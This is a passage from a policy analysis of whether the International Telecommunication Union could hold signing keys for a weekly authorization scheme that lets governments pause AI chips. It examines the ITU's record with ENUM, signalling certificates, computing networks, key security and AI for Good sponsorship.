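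RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam-based registry that distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, runs the central part of the system. It does so for the Internet Architecture Board, or IAB, a committee of engineers that oversees the internet's technical design. The IAB's instructions and ITU's *Interim procedures for Geographic Country Codes* (2007) set out how an organization gets to manage a country's numbers:

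1. The organization sends a request to RIPE NCC.
2. RIPE NCC announces the request in public and forwards it to the ITU's standardization bureau.
3. The bureau checks that the country code is in use and that the government concerned has approved this particular organization. It has 60 days.
4. If the government has not given its view, the bureau objects and asks for it.
5. RIPE NCC creates the entry only when the bureau confirms the request.

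The ITU has used its power to refuse requests. In 2005 the bureau blocked a request for the code 379, which belongs to the Vatican, because the Vatican had not approved the request (Hill, 2005, *Delegation request for 9.7.3.e164.arpa*). The next year it objected to a French request after the government reported a material error, as an ITU official wrote in *2.6.2.e164.arpa [Enum delegations for France]* (Hill, 2006). RIPE NCC had to respect both objections.

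This is the best example of the ITU controlling a technical system that somebody else runs. If the ITU doesn't respond, a new entry is blocked, as AI chips would be. But an approved entry stays in place until someone removes it, so the ITU could close its offices for a month without cutting anyone off. The decisions are also easy, because the bureau only has to find out what one government wants, not judge whether the entry is safe or wise. The government can change its mind at any time.

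The working methods are not suited to emergencies. The bureau and governments communicate formally by letter or fax, and may use email only for clarification. That is adequate for a system with 46 entries and almost no new requests.

### The 2026 dispute over closing the system

Few people use ENUM in this public form. Ibrahim (2026), who works for RIPE NCC, found in *Operational Review of Public ENUM Under e164.arpa* that 23 of the 46 entries had no technical problems, six had partial problems and 17 did not work.

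RIPE NCC started the dispute by accident in January, when it asked the ITU for guidance while considering whether to support the system in a newer tool for looking up registration data. In its *Request for guidance from ITU-T SG2 on ENUM (e164.arpa) implementation in RDAP* (2026), it also asked whether the ITU still considered the system active and whether winding it down would be appropriate.

In March the ITU asked governments whether to close the system or keep it, and gave them until August 15 to reply. ITU's *Member State consultation on closure of delegation of E.164 country codes* (2026) described traffic as "negligible for a number of years", although RIPE NCC had written two months earlier that it still saw a "non-negligible" number of queries.

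The IAB replied in June, in *In Response to Member State consultation on closure of delegation* (2026), that the consultation could be useful but should not decide the matter on its own, because closure would need coordination among the IAB, RIPE NCC and the ITU. In August, Ibrahim's *Draft liaison statement on Public ENUM under e164.arpa* (2026) proposed telling the ITU that RIPE NCC did not want the system closed. Some RIPE participants found the draft too long and too accommodating. In the same discussion, Reid (2026) wanted a short text that would leave no opening for "further unwelcome interference by the ITU".

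RIPE NCC's chief executive accepted Reid's wording, apologizing for the January request, withdrawing it and asking the ITU to treat it as never sent. RIPE NCC's *Public ENUM under e164.arpa* (2026) reached the ITU on August 27, less than two weeks before the relevant study group met. The study group's papers, listed in ITU's *Temporary Documents* (2026), include draft emails about the system and the ITU's contacts for the entries that don't work. This suggests officials meant to deal with the broken entries one by one.

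The ITU had answered RIPE NCC's question in its normal way, by consulting its members. But the engineers saw a body with one job in a shared system starting to decide the system's future. A treaty on AI chips would need to state very precisely what the ITU could decide beyond each week's signature, including whether it could propose ending the scheme.

### A trust anchor for telephone networks

The ITU may soon take on a role much closer to holding a root key. Telephone networks exchange messages to set up calls and deliver texts, and the engineers who designed the older systems left out security. Criminals can therefore fake a caller's number or intercept the codes that banks send by text. Since 2020 the ITU has published standards for signing these messages with X.509 certificates. ITU's *Requirements for issuing digital certificates for signalling security* acknowledges that the standards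 created a need for a root authority that all parties recognize.

Some participants wanted the ITU to serve as the trust anchor. According to ITU's *Signalling Security*, a 2021 workshop concluded that this role should go to a globally trusted standards body, "preferably one already in charge of numbering". Few other bodies fit that description, and the presenter at a 2022 ITU webinar explicitly named the ITU.

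ITU's *Requirements for issuing End-Entity and Certification Authority public key certificates* lists the Russian government, China's industry ministry, China Telecom, Brazil, India, Ghana, Sri Lanka, and companies from Israel and Austria among the backers of the certificate standard. No Western government is on the list. The draft does not address the hardest question, how to assign roles and structure the chain of trust, which Andreev said in a presentation was outside its scope. In July 2026 the responsible group settled the text and moved it to the government consultation stage, according to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026).

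A draft of a companion standard gave the role of anchor to the ITU's standardization bureau. In August, India's Department of Telecommunications' *Proposed modifications to E.RAA4Q.TSCA* (2026) asked members to reconsider that choice. UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Proposed modifications to E.RA4Q.TSCA* (2026) and Sweden's *Proposed modifications to E.RAA4Q.TSCA* (2026) also sought changes. The text reached the consultation stage on September 18 and is targeted for completion in 2027, according to ITU's *A Registration Authority Anchor for the purposes of supporting secure signalling*.

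The planned role is probably smaller than the webinar presenter had in mind. Member states would designate their own authorities, and the British and Swedish titles refer to "cross-border sharing" of information about national trust anchors, so the anchor would mostly keep a reliable directory. If the bureau gets the job, it will have to protect that directory against forgery and respond quickly when a country reports a stolen key. If it did this well for several years, that would be better evidence that the ITU is fit to sign authorizations for AI chips than anything in its record so far.

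Members do not always accept central systems of this kind, even for modest purposes. The same group had drafted requirements for a global registry of mobile phone identity numbers to help countries detect stolen and counterfeit phones. After consulting governments, it did not approve the draft in July.

The ITU already rejects some companies' applications for international telephone codes. ITU's *Executive summary of the SG2 meeting* (2026) reports that its numbering team worked on sixteen applications in about a year. In February, members advised against giving codes to two of the applicants. They approved codes for Myriota, an Australian satellite company, on the understanding that it would use them commercially and exclude "any military use cases". Bureau 1440, a Russian satellite company, received a vaguer reminder to follow the numbering rules. A ban on military use in an assignment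 letter is a useful precedent for Buterin's purposes, but the ITU would struggle to detect violations.

### Computing power networks

Unlike the weekly signature, the ITU's work on computing is meant to make use of spare capacity. A "computing power network" tracks which data centers have room and sends them tasks, much as a power grid balances supply and demand. China Telecom led work on the first framework, a 2021 standard called Y.2501, and China's other state-owned operators have promoted the idea at home. The framework separates the computing resources from the functions that control them, offer them to customers and manage the whole system.

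In February 2026 the numbering and operations group began more detailed work on these networks, with items on handling faults and on grading how well operators run them. It also received a paper on identifiers for computing power. A September proposal to the group covered managing networks that support "distributed model training and inference", meaning AI models that are trained or run across several sites. This is fairly close to the industrial AI that Buterin wants to be able to stop.

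Some of these standards could help with a register of AI data centers. If operators gave each pool of computing power an identifier and reported its capacity in a common format, governments could more easily compare their declarations. But the standards are voluntary and are meant to keep computing available. A network that spreads one training run over many smaller sites could make a register less useful, because each site might fall below the size that governments would have to report.

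The ITU's work is only marginally related to chip security. In July one of its groups agreed on a protocol for arranging "confidential computing" in 5G networks, which protects data inside a sealed part of a processor while the processor works on it. Confidential computing usually relies on remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about the software it is running for a distant computer to check. An AI chip could use the same method to prove that its lock was still working.

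But the ITU protocol coordinates such services across a network, and the main standards for attestation come from other organizations, including the IETF and the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. The engineers who would design and test the lock mostly work for chip companies. This is a limited problem, because a signer doesn't have to design the chip. It does need enough expertise to notice if a manufacturer has weakened the lock, and the ITU would probably have to get that expertise from outside.

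### What it takes to run a signing key

A body that signs for the world's AI chips would need at least the following:

- **Secure hardware.** The private key should stay inside a hardware security module that destroys it if someone tampers with the device.
- **Several people who must act together.** Otherwise one bribed, threatened or careless employee could sign or refuse alone.
- **Rehearsed ceremonies.** Staff should follow a written script in front of witnesses and cameras, so that outsiders can check what they did.
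- **Backup sites.** A fire, a blockade or a police raid in Geneva should not be able to stop the signature.
- **Cover at all hours.** The weekly signing takes minutes, but an intrusion or an urgent decision to pause could come on a Sunday night.

ICANN manages the key that secures the top of the domain name system. It keeps copies at two sites, in Virginia and California, and holds a public ceremony about four times a year to produce signatures with the key. Seven outside volunteers are assigned to each site, and at least three must attend to unlock the equipment. In February 2020, ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days because a safe would not open. The delay caused no harm because the previous ceremony had produced signatures well in advance. That April, because the pandemic made travel difficult, ICANN produced nine months of signatures at once.

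The ITU could not copy that safeguard. If it signed authorizations for the next nine months in advance, whoever held them could keep supplying the ITU's signature during a pause the ITU had called. The ITU could reasonably sign a few days early, but not much earlier.

The number of key holders also matters. Suppose the ITU had seven, any three of whom could sign, and each was unavailable 10 percent of the time. If their absences were independent, fewer than three would be available about one week in 5,700, which is more often than the one week in 15,500 that would keep the yearly risk of an accidental halt to 1 percent. An eighth holder would reduce that to about one week in 43,000. An epidemic or an evacuation could keep most of them away at once, so they should not all live in Geneva.

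Round-the-clock cover takes more staff. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,760 of them, so keeping one person on duty takes five employees. Keeping two on duty, so that nobody is alone with the equipment, takes ten. Ten people is a small team for a bank but a noticeable addition for an organization that is cutting its budget.

The threat from hackers is harder to quantify, but attackers have broken into comparable organizations. In 2016 hackers broke into the UN's civil aviation agency in Montreal. In 2019 attackers got into UN servers in Geneva and Vienna, and the UN did not tell most of its staff. Neither case proves anything about the ITU's own network, but the same attackers would have much more reason to target the ITU if it held the keys. The governments behind a chip treaty should require an independent security audit before the ITU creates a key and every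 year afterwards, and should publish at least the main findings.

### Hiring staff or paying an operator

The ITU could probably close the technical gap by hiring people with experience at banks, certification authorities or ICANN, which have solved most of these problems. It also has time, since Ansari estimates that the first working switch will arrive no earlier than late 2031. The ITU could spend two or three years issuing practice signatures, with no chips depending on them, to find out whether it can meet a weekly deadline.

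Hiring an outside operator would be quicker, and the ITU is used to working this way. A group recommended writing general rules for appointing such operators in 2012, and the ITU was still circulating a draft in January (ITU, 2026). The draft sets out how the ITU would call for offers and choose an organization to run a register, with criteria such as legal status, insurance and annual reporting. A later version, ITU's *Appointment and operations of registration authorities* (2026), has sections on oversight, disputes and termination. But according to an editors' note in the January draft, nothing in that draft implies that the ITU would sign a contract with the operator. Working without a contract might do for a list of identifiers, but the ITU would need a very strict one for a key to the world's AI chips.

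An operator would also weaken the ITU's independence. The ITU's premises have legal immunity under its agreement with Switzerland, but a company's normally do not. A court or security service could therefore halt the chips by ordering the company to stop signing. An operator in a dispute with the ITU could also halt them by refusing to sign. The quarrel over e164.arpa shows how a routine technical arrangement can lead to an argument about who is in charge.

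Dividing the work would reduce the risk. The operator could run the buildings and machines while ITU staff kept the cards that unlock the key, so the operator could not sign without them. The operator could still refuse to switch the machines on, so the ITU could hire two operators in different countries and give each a complete site. Either could then produce the signature with ITU staff present, and a government that wanted to cause a halt would have to stop both operators.

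The three signers would also have to use different operators. Two could easily end up with the same one, because few companies do such work and UN agencies already share a computing center in Geneva. A single court order or broken machine could then stop both signatures, and an undetected intruder might be able to copy both keys. The chip treaty should therefore require each signer to disclose its suppliers to the other two.

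## AI for Good and the ITU's standing in AI policy

The ITU would need governments to trust its judgment about AI, as well as secure premises and reliable operators. Most of its public reputation on AI comes from AI for Good, a program that promotes useful applications of AI and holds a large summit in Geneva every summer. Some of the companies that pay for the summit also own chips that the ITU might have to stop from running.

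### How the program works

The ITU started AI for Good in 2017 to find practical uses of AI for problems such as hunger and disease. According to ITU's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, AI for Good's early partners included the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs innovation contests, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. More than 50 UN bodies now take part, and Switzerland co-convenes the program. Between summits, it runs almost daily webinars, contests for start-ups, and an online network with about 55,000 members.

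Attendance at the AI for Good summit grew from about 500 in 2017 to 5,000 in 2024, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). The usual figure for 2025, over 11,000, also counts people who came to Geneva for a UN conference on the information society, so the summit may have grown less than it seems. Much of the summit resembles a trade fair, and the exhibits planned for 2026 included a hand exoskeleton for rehabilitation and a robot that makes raclette.

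The summit has separate tracks for governance and standards, which each took up one of the last two days in 2025. On the governance day, ministers, companies and researchers hold discussions that the chairs then summarize, but governments don't negotiate a binding text. Other standards organizations take part in the standards day, including ISO and IEC, with which the ITU has built a database of more than 800 AI standards and related publications.

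### The 2026 summit and the UN's Global Dialogue

The 2026 summit ran from July 7 to 10. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, a figure that again includes the information society event. The ITU announced a group to study AI agents, and the group will work on digital identity and on keeping agents accountable. The AI for Good Global Commission also met for the first time. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair.

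The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place at the same convention center on July 6 and 7. It is separate from the ITU's own governance day. The General Assembly created it, the UN Secretary-General facilitates it, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session. The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the work. In her summit keynote, *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that leaders from more than 160 countries had taken part.

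The UN's scientific panel provided a preliminary report as groundwork. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, complained that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely setting the speed and direction of AI, according to eTrade for all.

Coordinating the Dialogue gave the ITU visibility and experience in consulting governments, but no authority over their decisions. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, so the ITU will not have the advantage of hosting it alongside its own summit.

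### Who pays for the summit

The ITU deserves some credit for publishing its sponsors' payments. Its *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists payments for the 2025 summit that add up to about 2.7 million Swiss francs, equivalent to a little under 2 percent of the ITU's annual budget. The Swiss foreign ministry gave the most, 260,000 francs, followed by the law firm DLA Piper with 250,000. Organizations listed under China paid about 820,000 francs and those listed under the United States about 740,000. Neither group dominated, but together they provided more than half of the money.

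Several contributors run large data centers, and a pause would probably stop many of their machines.

| Company | Paid for the 2025 summit (francs) | Paid for other ITU work in 2025 (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 221,000 | None listed |
| China Telecom | 187,500 | None listed |
| Microsoft | 180,000 | 107,000 |
| China Unicom | 136,000 | None listed |
| Amazon | 75,000 | 105,000 |
| Alibaba | 50,000 | None listed |
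| Google | None listed | 786,000 |

ITU's *2025 AI for Good Global Summit Sponsorships Exhibition brochure* priced the top "Diamond" package at 250,000 francs. The package included a presentation on the main stage, a seat at a lunch with UN leaders, two seats at the AI governance lunch, and help in arranging up to three private meetings with other participants. China Telecom paid exactly 25 percent less than that price, presumably because of a member's discount.

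No one would object if a trade association sold the same sponsorship package, but it is harder to defend at a UN event where the lunch guests have come to discuss how to govern the sponsor's products.

Microsoft was a Diamond sponsor again in 2026, along with the Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati research center, according to the ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026). Google, Lenovo and TikTok sponsored at lower levels. The ITU also introduced a general participation fee, though government delegations, UN agencies, civil society organizations and people under 18 still attend for free. Ticket sales could make the summit less dependent on sponsors if the ITU used the money for that purpose.

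### What the ITU has published about computing power

Experts on controlling AI through its hardware have been advising the ITU since at least 2024. In *AI Governance Day*, a report on that year's governance event, the ITU secretariat thanked Lennart Heim and Mauricio Baker of RAND for their comments on "compute governance", the use of chips and data centers to regulate AI. Both also reviewed the report's vocabulary.

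The following year's report, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), covers the subject at more length. Robert Trager of Oxford University and his team advised the ITU on the 2025 governance event, and Sumaya Nur Adan led the drafting of the white paper that makes up the report's first half. The white paper's infrastructure chapter repeats the Oxford count of countries with AI data centers and adds that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work.

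The same chapter describes the chip supply chain as splitting in two, one part led by the United States and its allies and the other by China. This split would make the weekly signature harder to introduce, because manufacturers in both parts would have to install the lock, and neither side could force the other to do so by cutting off its supply of chips.

The white paper's section on verification is less than two pages long. It defines verification as one party's ability to confirm what another has done or claimed, such as how much computing power it used to train and run AI. The paper says verification would help with "trust, accountability, and enforcement" and compares it to the checks in arms control treaties. But the section doesn't propose a way to stop chips or name an organization to do the checking.

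Its main source, *Verification of Frontier AI* by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is more specific and describes a possible reporting system. Developers would notify their government or a "designated international body" before a large training run, and companies that rent out computing power would check for this notice before granting access. The board thought this was technically feasible but was less sure about building verification into the chips. Experts' estimates for that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

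The ITU could plausibly receive the notices, because it already handles satellite filings in much the same way. Holding a key would be a much larger responsibility, since a failure could affect every chip in the world, while a late or missing notice would affect only one training run.

Baker and Trager both attended the expert roundtable behind the board's brief. So did Aaron Scher, whose draft treaty leaves out existing UN agencies. Some of the people who think hardest about controlling AI chips therefore know the ITU or its advisers personally, so the ITU's absence from their proposals is slightly stronger evidence against it than if they had never come across it.

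None of these texts commits the ITU's members to anything. According to a disclaimer in the ITU report, its conclusions "do not necessarily reflect the views of ITU or its membership". The secretariat offered the report as input to the Global Dialogue, but that does not make it a decision by governments. The ban on governance work that the United States proposed in Doha would probably have ended the series.

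### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, was due to give a keynote at the summit on July 8, 2025. In *AI for Good (Appearance?)*, Birhane (2025) writes that organizers told her two hours beforehand that the talk needed substantial changes. She had sent them an abstract more than a month earlier and the slides a week earlier.

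The organizers gave Birhane a choice between an onstage conversation without slides and a heavily cut talk. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and dropped a slide that accused Meta of illegally downloading data. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco.

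Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organizers would have accepted the slide if she had added hundreds of other logos, so that those five companies did not stand out. They told her to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later. She thinks another speaker's casual suggestion that she talk to The New York Times may have worried them. She gave the talk with the slide in it, but the online video lacks the first five or six minutes.

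The ITU replied that speakers were free to give their "personal viewpoints" on technology's place in society. It did not deny demanding the cuts, according to Coda Story, a news outlet that published a shorter version of Birhane's essay. Nearly all the details come from her, but she published the slides from before and after the changes, so her account is probably accurate in outline.

Sponsorship explains only some of the requests. Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco together paid 315,000 francs for that summit, and Google paid for other ITU work, but Meta and Palantir do not appear in the ITU's list of contributors for the year. Companies also matter to the organizers as a source of speakers. Birhane counted 37 people from industry among the 82 on the main stage, compared with five from universities and three from civil society.

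The changes concerning Israel look more like caution toward governments. The ITU uses the word "Palestine" in its own documents, such as its 2025 accounts, which list a Lithuanian payment for "Support to Palestine". An accusation of genocide from the main stage would have been much more sensitive, particularly in Washington. That same month, AFP's *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was backing Bogdan-Martin for a second term. She told AFP that the world urgently needed a common approach to regulating AI, but would not comment on the low-regulation plan Trump had just published.

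There is no public evidence that any company or government asked for the cuts. The organizers may have guessed what would cause trouble. Such self-censorship would in one respect be worse for a potential signer than an open threat, because it may go unnoticed, whereas an official can report or refuse a threat.

The ITU could reasonably have a rule against accusing member states or companies at its events. UN agencies have to work with all their members, and speakers can agree to such a rule when they accept an invitation. But the organizers should have told Birhane about any such rule when she sent her abstract. A signer that applied unwritten rules at the last minute would quickly lose the trust of anyone whose chips depended on it.

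### Access for poorer countries and rivals

Supporters have good evidence that the program reaches governments that other AI events may overlook. Ministers from 100 countries, more than half of them developing countries, came to Geneva for the 2025 events. The Stimson Center's *AI for Good Global Perspectives July 2025 Summit* (2025) calls the program the UN's leading annual forum on using AI for health, climate and development. A small country with few specialists benefits a good deal from free entry to a place where it can meet companies, regulators and other UN agencies.

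The ITU also offers practical help outside the summit. Japan paid for a project that trained 253 people from 16 member states in Asia and the Pacific in 2025. The ITU plans AI clubs for schoolchildren in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, with money from Google's charitable arm and the musician will.i.am's foundation. It also runs a shared platform that gives researchers computing power, data and models.

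The summit draws participants from many countries, but in 2025, 79 percent came from developed countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026*. In 2024, 62 percent were European and 5 percent were African. Free entry only partly addresses this imbalance, because Geneva is expensive and far from most of the world.

AI for Good brings American and Chinese institutions together. Both countries planned national pavilions for 2026. The advertised speakers included the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, a president of Microsoft, and the head of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Contacts like these could help in an emergency, when officials need to know whom to call.

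### Whether a good host would make a good signer

Taking part in AI for Good requires very little of a government, which can set up a pavilion, send a minister and ignore the other participants' recommendations. A signer needs governments to accept decisions that hurt them, and the summit does not test whether they would. The United States planned a pavilion for July and by November was trying to end the ITU's work on AI governance, so its willingness to attend was a poor indicator of how much ITU authority it would accept.

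Publishing reports builds a more relevant kind of trust, but mostly in the ITU's advisers. If the ITU's white paper on verification is sound, much of the credit belongs to Oxford. The ITU would need its own experts or a permanent panel to judge whether an AI system was dangerous enough to halt.

The ITU could make better use of its position as a host by inviting officials from the countries with the most chips to rehearse a pause, including a false alarm and an argument over when to restart. The exercise would show participants whether they could agree on the facts within a week. It would probably also show them quite soon whether they wanted the ITU to have a key.

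### Stopping a sponsor's chips

The seven companies in the table gave the ITU about 1.85 million francs for all purposes in 2025, equivalent to 1.2 percent of its annual budget. The ITU could easily survive without this money. AI for Good would have more trouble, because six of the companies provided nearly a third of the sponsorship for its 2025 summit. Google's contribution went toward teaching AI and robotics, so losing it would hurt some of the poorer members whose votes the ITU might need to defend a halt.

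Because all sponsors would depend on the same weekly signature, none could bargain for an exemption as it might with an ordinary regulator, and all would want the ITU to keep signing. This would include American and Chinese sponsors, which compete on almost everything else. Their influence would make an accidental halt less likely, but it would also make it harder for the ITU to call a halt when one was necessary.

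Bogdan-Martin's role as vice-chair of the new commission creates a similar problem. Benioff helps lead the commission, and his company sells AI services, so a pause would damage its business. A Secretary-General who had to decide whether to withhold the signature should not also be the commission's vice-chair.

The simplest remedy would be for the ITU, before accepting a key, to stop taking money from companies with locked chips. By the 2025 figures, this would cost the summit about 850,000 francs. The ITU could replace that by selling about 955 more mid-level passes at that year's price of 890 francs, which seems achievable for an event of this size. It would also have to find another donor for Google's training project, perhaps among the governments that want the ITU to be independent.
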